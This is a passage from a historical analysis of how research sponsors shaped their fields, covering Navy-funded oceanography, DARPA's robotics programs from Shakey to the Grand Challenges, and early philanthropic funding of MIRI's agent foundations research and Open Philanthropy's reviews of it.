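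Tharp's memoir gives further reasons to doubt that secrecy was the main obstacle. The German ship *Meteor* collected soundings in the 1920s that could have shown the ridge continuing into the South Atlantic, but nobody analyzed them for this because scientists at the time cared more about currents and the properties of seawater. Heezen at first dismissed Tharp's valley as "girl talk" because it looked too much like continental drift, and their boss, Maurice Ewing, violently opposed the idea. Secrecy probably delayed the theory by some years by keeping data from geologists who could have interpreted them, but a delay of three decades is much harder to believe.

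### Alvin and the search for new sponsors

The Navy wanted Alvin for deep-sea salvage and for work on a system to detect Soviet submarines. Few Woods Hole scientists could think of a use for it during planning. In its first three years it did mostly Navy work, including the search for a hydrogen bomb that fell into the Mediterranean in 1966. Later, with money from other agencies, scientists used it to explore hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the ocean floor surrounded by animals whose food chain depends on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

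The Navy's needs led to Alvin being built and, for some years, determined what it did. Scientists had not asked for such a vehicle, so a sponsor that followed their wishes might never have built one. Although Alvin's early missions delayed its use for research, the Navy's investment made that research possible.

The example of policy advice dates from when military money was running out. Charles Hollister, a marine geologist and dean at Woods Hole, lost funding for research on deep-sea sediments and turned to the disposal of nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy paid him to study the seabed as a possible site. When the government chose to focus on burying waste on land, Hollister lobbied Congress and went on television to argue for the seabed. Watkins and Ohnesorge say that he disputed or disregarded evidence of the risks, and presume that success would have brought his program more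 money. Hollister may also have sincerely believed that the seabed was the better site. Because his sponsor was the Department of Energy rather than the Navy, the episode is better evidence of what researchers do after losing a patron than of the Navy's influence.

### Why scientists' own accounts are unreliable

Most oceanographers who took Navy money remembered it as having few conditions. In 2000 the Office of Naval Research (ONR) commissioned interviews with scientists it had supported, as part of a celebration of its history, and most of them praised it for funding basic research. They often joked about "painting their projects blue", which meant pretending that pure research had military value to get money.

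Oreskes thinks scientists more often "painted their projects white", by describing military work as pure research. One of her main examples is the submersible Alvin. Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* summarizes the usual story, in which scientists built Alvin to test whether there were hot springs along the ocean ridges. That story leaves out the three years of Navy missions. The omission alone is weak evidence, because a writer listing only the scientific dives would have an innocent reason to skip those years. The claim that curiosity about hot springs led to Alvin is harder to explain innocently, since the Navy had wanted it for salvage.

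Watkins and Ohnesorge discuss several possible motives. Some scientists may have deceived themselves, and some may have wanted to seem trustworthy. Many also shared the Navy's anti-communism and took its priorities for granted. Tuboly, another reviewer, quotes Oreskes's description of the result: "the extrinsically motivated became the intrinsically interesting". Someone who trains on sonar problems will probably come to find them interesting, and can honestly answer no if an interviewer later asks whether the Navy told them what to study.

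This seriously weakens a common defense of concentrated funding. Researchers who say nobody told them what to work on may be telling the truth, but a sponsor can steer a field without giving orders, by deciding which problems newcomers meet first and which ones lead to a career. Watkins and Ohnesorge add that it undermines a popular idea in philosophy of science, that outside values are acceptable in research as long as scientists are open about them, because scientists can't disclose an influence they haven't noticed.

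Complaints about funders need the same caution. In 1959 Fye told the NSF that reliance on military projects had always influenced the direction of research to some degree. This supports Oreskes, but Fye was asking the NSF for money and had reason to say it. A scientist's denial of influence shouldn't count as evidence of influence either, because then nothing a scientist said could count against the theory. Records of which proposals a sponsor refused and which projects ended when its needs changed are more reliable than complaints or denials.

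### The case for the Navy

The records also contain good evidence that ONR gave scientists a lot of freedom. In 1949 Knauss was its only program officer for oceanography, and his only training was a wartime undergraduate degree in meteorology that included one course on the ocean. He could hardly have managed the scientists' research in detail. Scripps and Woods Hole each had a contract for $125,000 a year. Their directors could move money and people between projects or start new ones, and had to send only a brief progress report every quarter.

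Oreskes answers that ONR had a legal duty to support the Navy's mission, so it cannot have ignored usefulness. She also points out that other Navy offices paid for oceanography with narrower aims. But research can be both fundamental and useful to the Navy, as Stommel's was. Officials sometimes supplied the military justification themselves. In the early 1970s, some Woods Hole researchers won ONR money and later found that the office had made up a military purpose that was not in their proposals.

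ONR also built up the field beyond its own immediate needs. It helped start or expand oceanography at several universities and provided many of them with ships. In 1957 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to study what oceanography needed, and the resulting committee called for the government to double its support for basic research over ten years. ONR's coordination was limited, because each laboratory still ran its own ships. Byrne and Dinsmore repeat a rumor that several laboratories had once sent ships to the Mediterranean without knowing about each other's voyages.

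### Gaps that nobody intended

The Navy paid for a great deal of research on underwater sound, and the NSF paid for much of the research on marine life. Neither seems to have funded much research on how sound affects marine animals. This gap could have arisen without anyone suppressing the question, but it benefited the Navy, because the answers might have shown that its equipment was harmful.

The gap became a problem in the early 1990s, when oceanographers proposed using sound to measure ocean warming. The speed of sound in water depends on temperature, so changes in the travel time of loud pulses would reveal changes in temperature. Marine biologists and environmentalists objected that the pulses might hurt whales. Decades of Navy support had given the oceanographers the method but little knowledge of marine biology and few professional ties to biologists, so they were unprepared for this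 obvious concern and dismissed it. A long and expensive conflict followed, and a California court ruled against the oceanographers.

Researchers have since studied the effects of underwater noise, often with Navy money. Wade, Whitehead and Weilgart (2010), in *Conflict of interest in research on anthropogenic noise and marine mammals*, examined six reviews of this work and the papers they cited. The reviews were 2.3 times as likely to cite a paper as finding no effect if the military had funded it. The Acoustic Ecology Institute's *Bias in Military (or Conservation) Funded Ocean Noise Research* gives a less alarming reading of the same data. Fewer than 30 percent of the 67 military-funded papers found no effect, about half found an effect, and the rest reported both. Most of the bias came from the military's own laboratories. Navy-funded studies at universities and other outside institutions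 had results similar to those of studies with no interested sponsor.

This comparison is reassuring about whether a sponsor's money biases the answers independent scientists reach. It is much weaker evidence about whether the money affects which questions they choose, because it includes only funded, published studies.

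## Defense funding and robotics research, 1966 to the 2020s

American robotics research also developed with defense funding, but its main sponsor changed the funding conditions several times in thirty years. Those changes help separate the effects of military sponsorship from the effects of the conditions attached to it.

The sponsor was the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Defense Department created in 1958. Congress added "Defense" to the name in 1972, making it DARPA, as a reminder of whom the agency was supposed to serve.

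### Shakey and the years of easy money

In 1964 Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wrote a proposal for an intelligent robot. In 1966 DARPA agreed to pay for it, and six years later Rosen's team presented Shakey, named for the way it shook as it moved. DARPA's *Shakey the Robot* describes it as the first mobile robot with enough artificial intelligence to find its own way through a set of rooms. It carried a television camera, a range finder and a radio link.

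SRI's military justification for the work was to develop machines that could collect and send information in a hostile environment. But building the robot, Shakey, took a lot of basic research on vision, language and planning, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a National Academies history of federal funding for the field. One product of the work was STRIPS, a planning program that outlasted the robot. It lists what each possible action requires and what it changes, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

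In those years, DARPA's computing office approved proposals in weeks or even days and attached few conditions, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled that his group treated a DARPA grant as "our money now to go do what we wanted with".

Most of the money went to a few universities, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and the office recruited its managers from the researchers it funded. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, apparently reviewed a major MIT proposal without outside advice, and later went to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman found surprisingly few complaints about this, even from researchers outside this group.

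A more serious criticism is that a few favored centers can come to share the same opinions and keep other ideas out. This may have happened with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 1969 two MIT researchers, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published a book criticizing these networks. One historian whom Roland and Shiman cite believes it nearly stopped American work on them. The book would probably have done less damage in a field with more independent funders.

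### New tests of military relevance

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Defense Department to support basic research only if it had "direct and apparent" usefulness to a specific military function, as the National Academies explain. Roland and Shiman describe it more loosely as a ban on basic research. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

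Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, recalled that his staff emphasized possible impact instead of theory in their AI submissions to Congress. He also changed the program itself by adding more development work, because a program with a smaller share of pure research was easier to defend.

George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, went further, asking of every proposal what was new about it, how he would measure success, and what "mid-term exams" it would have to pass. When a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions, he called the idea irresponsible. In the early 1970s, DARPA's computing office had spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research and 40 percent on applied research. By the 1980 budget, the split was 42 to 58.

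Robotics suffered especially. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical report on AI for Britain's civilian research council and criticized robotics most sharply. The Pentagon set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, even though Shakey's builders at SRI had done what the agency originally wanted. The shift hurt SRI because it had committed so heavily to robotics.

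Heilmeier's demand for measurable results had a reasonable purpose, and Roland and Shiman report that it forced some useful reforms. It worked badly when nobody had agreed on the measure. DARPA ended a five-year speech recognition program in the 1970s even though Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. The agency and the researchers had never settled the details of the test. IBM kept working on speech recognition, and two former Carnegie Mellon students later founded Dragon Systems, whose successful dictation software descended from the canceled program.

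### Kahn's technology base and Cooper's three machines

Robert Kahn, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 and wanted to restore its support for basic research. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year program, costing roughly $650 million to $730 million, to fund work on microchips, computers with many processors, and AI.

Kahn described this as building a "technology base". If researchers improved the basic components, useful machines would follow, but nobody could say in advance which machines or when. He compared a demand for specific results to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark, before they left, to describe what they would find.

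Robert Cooper, DARPA's director since 1981, liked the program but didn't think Congress would pay for it in that form. He wanted Kahn to name military machines and give dates for them. Kahn made concessions in later drafts, though not enough for Cooper. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to the agency, rewrite the plan.

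The resulting program, Strategic Computing, was meant to produce one application for each military service. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to advise pilots in flight, the Navy a system to help commanders manage battles, and the Army an autonomous land vehicle. The vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers per hour, scout a target and report back. Kahn had originally suggested an underwater vehicle, but the Navy was already doing secret research of that kind.

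The new plan also reversed Kahn's order of work. Kahn expected better chips to make better computers possible, and better computers to run better AI. In the final version, planners would start from the three applications, work out what AI each needed, and then decide what computers and chips to develop. Roland and Shiman argue that the plan never reconciled these two approaches and that this kept DARPA from running a coherent program.

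DARPA spent almost exactly $1 billion on Strategic Computing over about ten years, and the spending did not come at the expense of basic research. According to the National Academies' history, federal funding for basic AI research rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988. Funding for applied research grew faster, from about $62 million to $188 million, so its share of the total rose from 58 to 69 percent. The National Academies warn that officials divided basic from applied research somewhat arbitrarily.

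In 1988, defense agencies supplied 59 percent of the money for basic research and 95 percent of the money for applied research. Counting DARPA, the rest of the Defense Department and all the civilian agencies as three funders gives a Herfindahl index of about 0.37 for basic research and 0.67 for applied research. An AI researcher with a theoretical question therefore had more places to apply than one who wanted to build a large working system.

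An essay published by the Good Science Project credits the three applications with winning DARPA its larger computing budget, and concludes that Kahn and Cooper both had a point. If the alternative was no new program, Cooper's promises were good for research. But researchers then had to work under those promises, which could harm their work, as the land vehicle shows.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

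In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. Universities and other companies would develop better vision software for Martin to install. Clint Kelly, who managed the program, had asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and raised the targets by about 20 percent. After they objected, he compromised on a schedule they still considered too difficult.

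DARPA then added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first planned one, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings. The contracts for vision research ran late. Carnegie Mellon had its contract by January 1985, but MIT waited until that August and three other institutions until 1986. Martin therefore had to show the vehicle to the public before much of the research behind it had started.

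Martin built a ten-foot-high, eight-wheeled vehicle, mostly from off-the-shelf parts. Its software detected the edges of the road in a video image, calculated the center line and steered along it. At the May demonstration the vehicle covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace. It used vision for 870 of those meters, and the rules allowed it to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance.

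Later demonstrations called for higher speeds, sharp curves and obstacles. The engineers found that getting a computer to recognize a road was much harder than expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt tracked onto the pavement all caused the system to make errors. One program assumed the ground was flat, which made it fast but useless on hills. Its replacement could handle hills but not curves, and a version that handled both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

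Martin always had another demonstration a few months away, so it concentrated on whatever would meet the next target. University researchers were supposed to try out their own ideas on the vehicle, but they rarely could. The company ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. Its computers did not use the universities' standard operating system, and it had no connection to the network that researchers used to exchange software. The deadlines also left little time for questions best studied slowly, such as how to divide an image into meaningful parts. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon feared that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

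The vehicle did improve, and in November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometers per hour, four more than DARPA required, and steered around trash cans in the road. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to review the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He complained that the company spent much of its time looking for existing techniques that would get it through a demonstration. The Army had shown little interest in the program, and one officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA dropped the milestones and canceled the program in April 1988.

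DARPA also paid Carnegie Mellon to build Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van that researchers could use for riskier experiments away from the press. In early tests it moved at ten centimeters per second. Carnegie Mellon kept improving it after the Army vehicle was gone. A successor, Navlab II, used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted, and reached 62 miles per hour on the highway.

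Navlab and the Army vehicle had the same sponsor and worked on the same problem, so the contrast between them suggests that the schedule and publicity did more harm than military money itself. The comparison is imperfect because Navlab's researchers had several more years and faster computers, and a university had more reason than a defense contractor to care about general results.

Firm targets worked well elsewhere in Strategic Computing, where speech recognition met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. This time DARPA and the researchers agreed in advance on how to test their systems, and annual comparisons spread the best methods quickly. The National Academies note that the comparisons may also have narrowed the range of methods people tried. Testers can score a speech transcript against a correct answer, whereas a vision system that passes on one road may fail on the next.

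Having an interested military user also helped, but it did not guarantee success. Naval officers tested the battle management software at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and told the developers what to change, and the Navy got planning tools it could use. The Air Force was just as interested in the pilot's associate and took over much of its planning. In a 1988 demonstration, the associate needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of calculations. The planners were counting on faster computers to close the gap, but the system never entered service.

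DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and then withdrew its support. The official who made the decision feared that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help DARPA's enemies. The historians never got full access to the agency's files, and found better documents in the attics and basements of former employees. Their account of the land vehicle is still fairly reliable, because it includes complaints that researchers made while the program was still paying them.

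### Prizes for a shared goal

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004 on very different terms. Its first Grand Challenge offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a desert course of about 140 miles fastest. Nobody won, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours.

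The military had an interest in the contest, since Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. But DARPA chose only the task and let the teams decide how to do it. Universities, companies and volunteers supplied much of the money and labor. Many designs competed on the same course, so everyone could see which ones worked. Failure in 2004 was embarrassing, but DARPA had not promised anyone a finished vehicle, so it could hold the race again.

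The contest coordinated scattered groups by giving them a common problem and a fair way to compare their solutions. It is harder to say how much of the progress the prize caused. William Whittaker, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, ran the laboratory that had built Navlab, so the contest drew on twenty years of earlier work, much of it paid for by DARPA. Sensors and computers had also improved greatly. But the best distance rose from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months, which is too fast for better hardware alone to explain. Google later hired leading members of both teams for its self-driving car project.

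The DARPA Robotics Challenge, held from 2012 to 2015, followed the Fukushima nuclear accident. Robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, climb stairs and do other jobs that a disaster might require. DARPA lent several teams identical humanoid robots and paid for simulation software that others could also use. In the final, three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and a South Korean team won by finishing them in under 45 minutes. Many of the other robots fell over. The contest gave the field better shared tools and a realistic idea of how far it had to go, but it did not produce a robot ready for a real disaster.

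### Military aims in calls for basic research

Prizes are a small part of defense funding. Academics more often respond to calls for proposals, which AI safety donors also use. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined what the Defense Department asked for in calls issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

The study began with 46,175 funding calls from the US government's public grants database. Keeping only those from the Defense Department left 9,292, and keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents. The researchers made the collection searchable and used software to group calls with nearly identical titles, which revealed programs that the department reissued regularly. They also used it to sort passages into 40 topics according to which words tended to appear together. The software helped them decide what to read, but they drew their conclusions from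 reading selected calls closely. They focused on three recurring programs that the department classed as basic research, and on DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

Many of the basic research calls included military aims. A 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" research and quoted the department's definition of basic research, which excludes work with specific applications in mind, but it also required the research to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call, for historically Black colleges and universities, proposed that laser sensing research could support "field artillery targeting".

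A program's aims could also shift over time. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine connections to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years these connections were meant to integrate soldiers with AI systems.

Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about military uses of their work, while the calls encourage them to think about problems as the military does. The quoted passages are good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence of what researchers did, because the study did not follow the grants or the resulting papers. It also did not count how many basic research calls had military aims, so it does not show how typical the examples are.

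Military language in a call for proposals, such as a line about artillery, might also direct the research, or it might only help an official justify funding it. Roberts emphasized military benefits in the 1970s partly to protect AI research from Congress, and Navy officials once invented military purposes for oceanographers' proposals. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether proposals without a plausible military use were less likely to win funding.

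Researchers also influenced the sponsor, as the calls show. New AI techniques tended to appear in them shortly after becoming popular in universities. In 2017 and 2018, officials still wrote of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and excluded it from several calls. From about 2020 they treated it as inevitable, although they kept listing its weaknesses. Military funders had again been slow to accept neural networks, but this mattered much less than before because companies were funding them on a huge scale.

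Some of the problems hardly changed. In 2010 DARPA asked for a camera that could be mounted on an unmanned ground vehicle and recognize actions, such as a car approaching a checkpoint. In 2021 it sought ways to help ground vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events their designers had not predicted. Martin's engineers had faced a similar problem with shadows and patched asphalt.

### What the military changed

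The results of the timing test differ by period. The Mansfield Amendment came before the move toward applied research, and Roberts's account of changing his program to satisfy Congress connects the two directly. In the recent calls, the military often adopted a technique after academics had made it popular.

Britain is a useful comparison because Lighthill wrote his report for a civilian sponsor that was not subject to the Mansfield Amendment, yet he criticized robotics more harshly than the rest of AI. American robotics might therefore have lost funding in the 1970s even under a civilian sponsor, since early robots had disappointed many people. The two cases are not fully independent, because Lighthill's report helped prompt the Pentagon's review.

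Civilian sponsors chose different problems. In Japan, where industry and civilian ministries paid for most robotics, researchers became known for factory robots and humanoids. In 1987 European governments and carmakers began Prometheus, a large self-driving project meant to make road traffic safer and smoother. In the United States, civilian agencies started the National Robotics Initiative in 2011 to develop robots that work alongside people. Military money probably explains why American researchers did so much work on vehicles for rough country, but not the general interest in self-driving, which Europeans pursued for civilian reasons. Of the six effects historians found in Navy oceanography, the effect on priorities is the easiest to see here.

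The clearest distortion is the land vehicle's schedule. It required the vehicle to drive faster by certain months, although no scientific finding suggested that this was the next step in computer vision, and the vision researchers had said the targets were unrealistic. The demonstrations took the vehicle away from the people who were supposed to improve it, which made the program less able to reach its own goal. The preference for vehicles over factory robots is not necessarily a distortion, since both can teach researchers how to make machines that see and plan.

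The pressure behind that schedule came from DARPA's need to show something to Congress, which had given it the money because of Cooper's promises. The Army barely wanted the vehicle, and Kahn and Cooper, who both wanted better AI, largely agreed on which research would produce it.

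## The first AI safety donors and mathematical alignment research

The first AI safety donors gave far less than any defense agency, and the field had hardly any researchers. The recipient with the fullest public record is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 and at first hoped to bring about superhuman AI. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the institute turned its attention to the dangers of such AI in 2005.

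### Private gifts to a small institute

The investor Peter Thiel matched other people's donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, up to $100,000, in a fundraiser that ended in February 2006. He remained an important donor until 2015, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Sums of this size mattered a great deal to the institute. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from it, more than the limit on Thiel's match.

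Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered a similar match of up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. The institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas and had found none. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists lifetime gifts of about $1.63 million each from Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation, not counting grants from a fund that Tallinn later financed.

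In its early years, the institute ran an annual conference, taught courses in clear thinking, and published essays on why advanced AI might be dangerous, but it did little mathematics. Tallinn wanted something more practical. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he said that tools for making AI safer were clearly worth more than awareness of the problem. One example was a hidden "tripwire" that would shut down an AI if it began to behave abnormally.

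Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, replied that this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suspected that the institute's concepts were too vague to apply to whatever AI people eventually built. He thought a company such as Google might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is.

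Two years later the institute announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of safe AI (MIRI, 2013). It explained that groups at Oxford and Cambridge could now do outreach with more prestige. It also expected mathematicians to work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on one draft within hours of it appearing online.

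The change matches what Tallinn had asked for, but MIRI did not mention a donor's request when it explained the change, and there is no evidence in the record that Tallinn or Thiel made their gifts conditional on it. Money affected the choice less directly. MIRI wrote that good research on AI strategy was "difficult to purchase" because so few people could do it, while a small mathematics workshop cost about $5,000, so an organization with little money had reason to prefer research it could buy in small amounts.

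MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) went further and left most outreach and strategy to other groups. This division of labor avoided duplication, and the organizations seem to have arranged it themselves, without a dominant donor.

### A program that has to trust its successor

One of MIRI's central research problems was self-modifying AI. An AI might become very powerful by repeatedly improving its own code, and its designers would want each version to keep the safety properties of the one before.

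Suppose an operating system may replace itself with a better version but must never overwrite a certain file. It installs a new version only after proving that the new version will leave the file alone. The new version will likewise act only after proving that the action won't harm the file. The old version cannot foresee all of those actions, so it has to establish that the new version's proofs are reliable in general. This means showing that, for every statement P about the file, if P is provable, then P is true.

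If both versions reason within the same formal system, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

Let P be the false statement "overwriting the file leaves it unchanged". If the system could prove that any proof it finds of P would be correct, then by Löb's theorem it could prove P, and its proofs would be worthless. A consistent system can therefore prove this about a statement only when it can already prove the statement itself. So the old version can't approve in advance a successor that reasons just as it does.

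One way around this is to give the old version stronger assumptions than the new one. Each upgrade uses up some of the extra strength until none remains. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar built software that lets a user choose how many upgrades, *n*, the system should be able to go through. This requires assuming that *n* extremely large infinite sets exist, each inside the next. A version that can go through *n* upgrades can approve one that can go through *n* − 1.

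*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) includes a review by an outside computer scientist who knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could do this to any chosen depth. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual program that updates itself.

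Real AI does not usually work by proving theorems, which raises the question of how this research applies to it. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, MIRI's director, Soares (2016), wrote that nobody there planned to build an AI out of theorem provers. He argued that logic was the best available language for describing what programs do. A practical system would use shortcuts, he wrote, but shortcuts that approximate an unworkable method would probably work badly too.

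Skeptics replied that an AI could learn to trust itself much as people do, by seeing when its reasoning succeeds. Soares thought this was plausible, and did not expect early advanced AI to be well understood in theory. He and the skeptics disagreed about how dangerous that would be, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

### The open call of 2015

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped found the year before. The institute invited short proposals for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and outside experts reviewed full proposals from the applicants who passed the first round. That July, the institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million, including about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

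Several teams, including groups at Berkeley and Oxford, studied how an AI could learn what people want by observing what they do. A Carnegie Mellon group worked on making AI systems explain their decisions. Other projects covered ways to detect when a learning system is about to fail, human control of weapons, and the effect of AI on the economy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research center shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

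This was a much broader agenda than MIRI's. The program included some agent foundations research, and Soares reports that it supported Kumar's attempt to develop the self-trusting software further. But MIRI lists only $412,252 in donations from the Future of Life Institute across all years, so it received less than 6 percent of the 2015 money.

Much of the difference probably came from who applied. Scientists strongly prefer calls that are close to their earlier work, as Myers found with medical researchers, and many of the academic winners proposed extensions of subjects they already knew. Soares wrote that MIRI, by contrast, deliberately chose questions that did not suit the established subfields of computer science, hoping that some important problems were neglected because they were awkward rather than hard. The call therefore shows that academics with safety money would mostly study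 subjects other than MIRI's, but not whether they were right to do so.

### Open Philanthropy's evaluation of MIRI

Karnofsky had been arguing with the institute since 2011. In a long critique, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, its director at the time, agreed with much of the criticism, especially about the institute's past organizational competence.

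Four years later Karnofsky was one of three people at Open Philanthropy whose judgments determined the size of its first grant to MIRI. The foundation considered the research so hard to assess that it set up an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five recent papers or results that it considered noteworthy. It favored work by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute.

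Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of four papers in detail. The foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Three of the papers got two outside reviews each, and Fallenstein and Kumar's got one because qualified reviewers were hard to find. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

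The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though they thought more highly of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Open Philanthropy, summarizing its advisers' view, compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation concluded that agent foundations had little potential compared with other research it might fund, but called this judgment "particularly tentative".

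Reviews of this kind measure mathematical quality better than relevance to safety. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. In comments that Soares published with the reply, Yudkowsky argued that the most useful ideas would look simple afterward, and that difficult proofs were often a sign that researchers were still confused. If he was right, impressive mathematics was the wrong thing for reviewers to look for, but a donor who accepted his argument would have had to rely almost entirely on trust.

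Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It decided on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It cited its uncertainty, the scarcity of people working on the problem, and the value of having some researchers who thought differently from everyone else. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken.

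The foundation said it would probably renew the grant after a year. To keep funding MIRI beyond two years, it would need to see a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the theory, good results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other benefit. These terms gave MIRI a reason to favor work that outsiders could judge.

### Larger grants and a change of mission

The first renewal was much larger than the original grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π but has not computed a much later one should think it equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here, because the definition of π already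 fixes the digit and an ideal reasoner would know it.

Most of the foundation's advisers remained skeptical, but it raised its support because the new review made it more plausible that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The foundation had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Period | Average per year |
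|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | about $1,330,000 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | about $3,850,000 |

Open Philanthropy made the 2019 grant in addition to the 2017 one, and relied on the combined judgments of a committee on support for effective altruism to set the amount. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The foundation had earlier described MIRI as closely aligned with its own values, especially on effective altruism. These shared values probably helped MIRI get money that its reviews alone would not have justified.

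By 2020 MIRI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose grants it expected to cover about 60 percent of its budget for that year and the next (MIRI 2020). Of this, $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had agreed to give through the foundation. After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy dropped the arrangement, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole amount. That raised the couple's share of MIRI's expected budget from about 50 to 60 percent, and their contribution to its Herfindahl index from 0.25 to 0.36.

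Meanwhile, MIRI's interests had changed. In May 2016, before the first grant, it had announced a machine learning agenda to pursue alongside agent foundations. From 2017 its main effort was a new alignment program that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

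In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. The public response to ChatGPT and its successors had made such an agreement seem a little more achievable. MIRI said it would continue some research. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, publicly disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

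### Why agent foundations shrank

Open Philanthropy's doubts had their clearest effect in 2016, when it turned down the larger grant that would have paid for four to six more researchers. That many people could have made a noticeable difference in a small subfield. In 2017 Dewey estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI. Dewey thought some of it deserved support because others would neglect it, but considered MIRI's existing size about right. When one foundation is by far the largest possible funder of a subfield, its opinion of how big the subfield should be can determine how big it gets.

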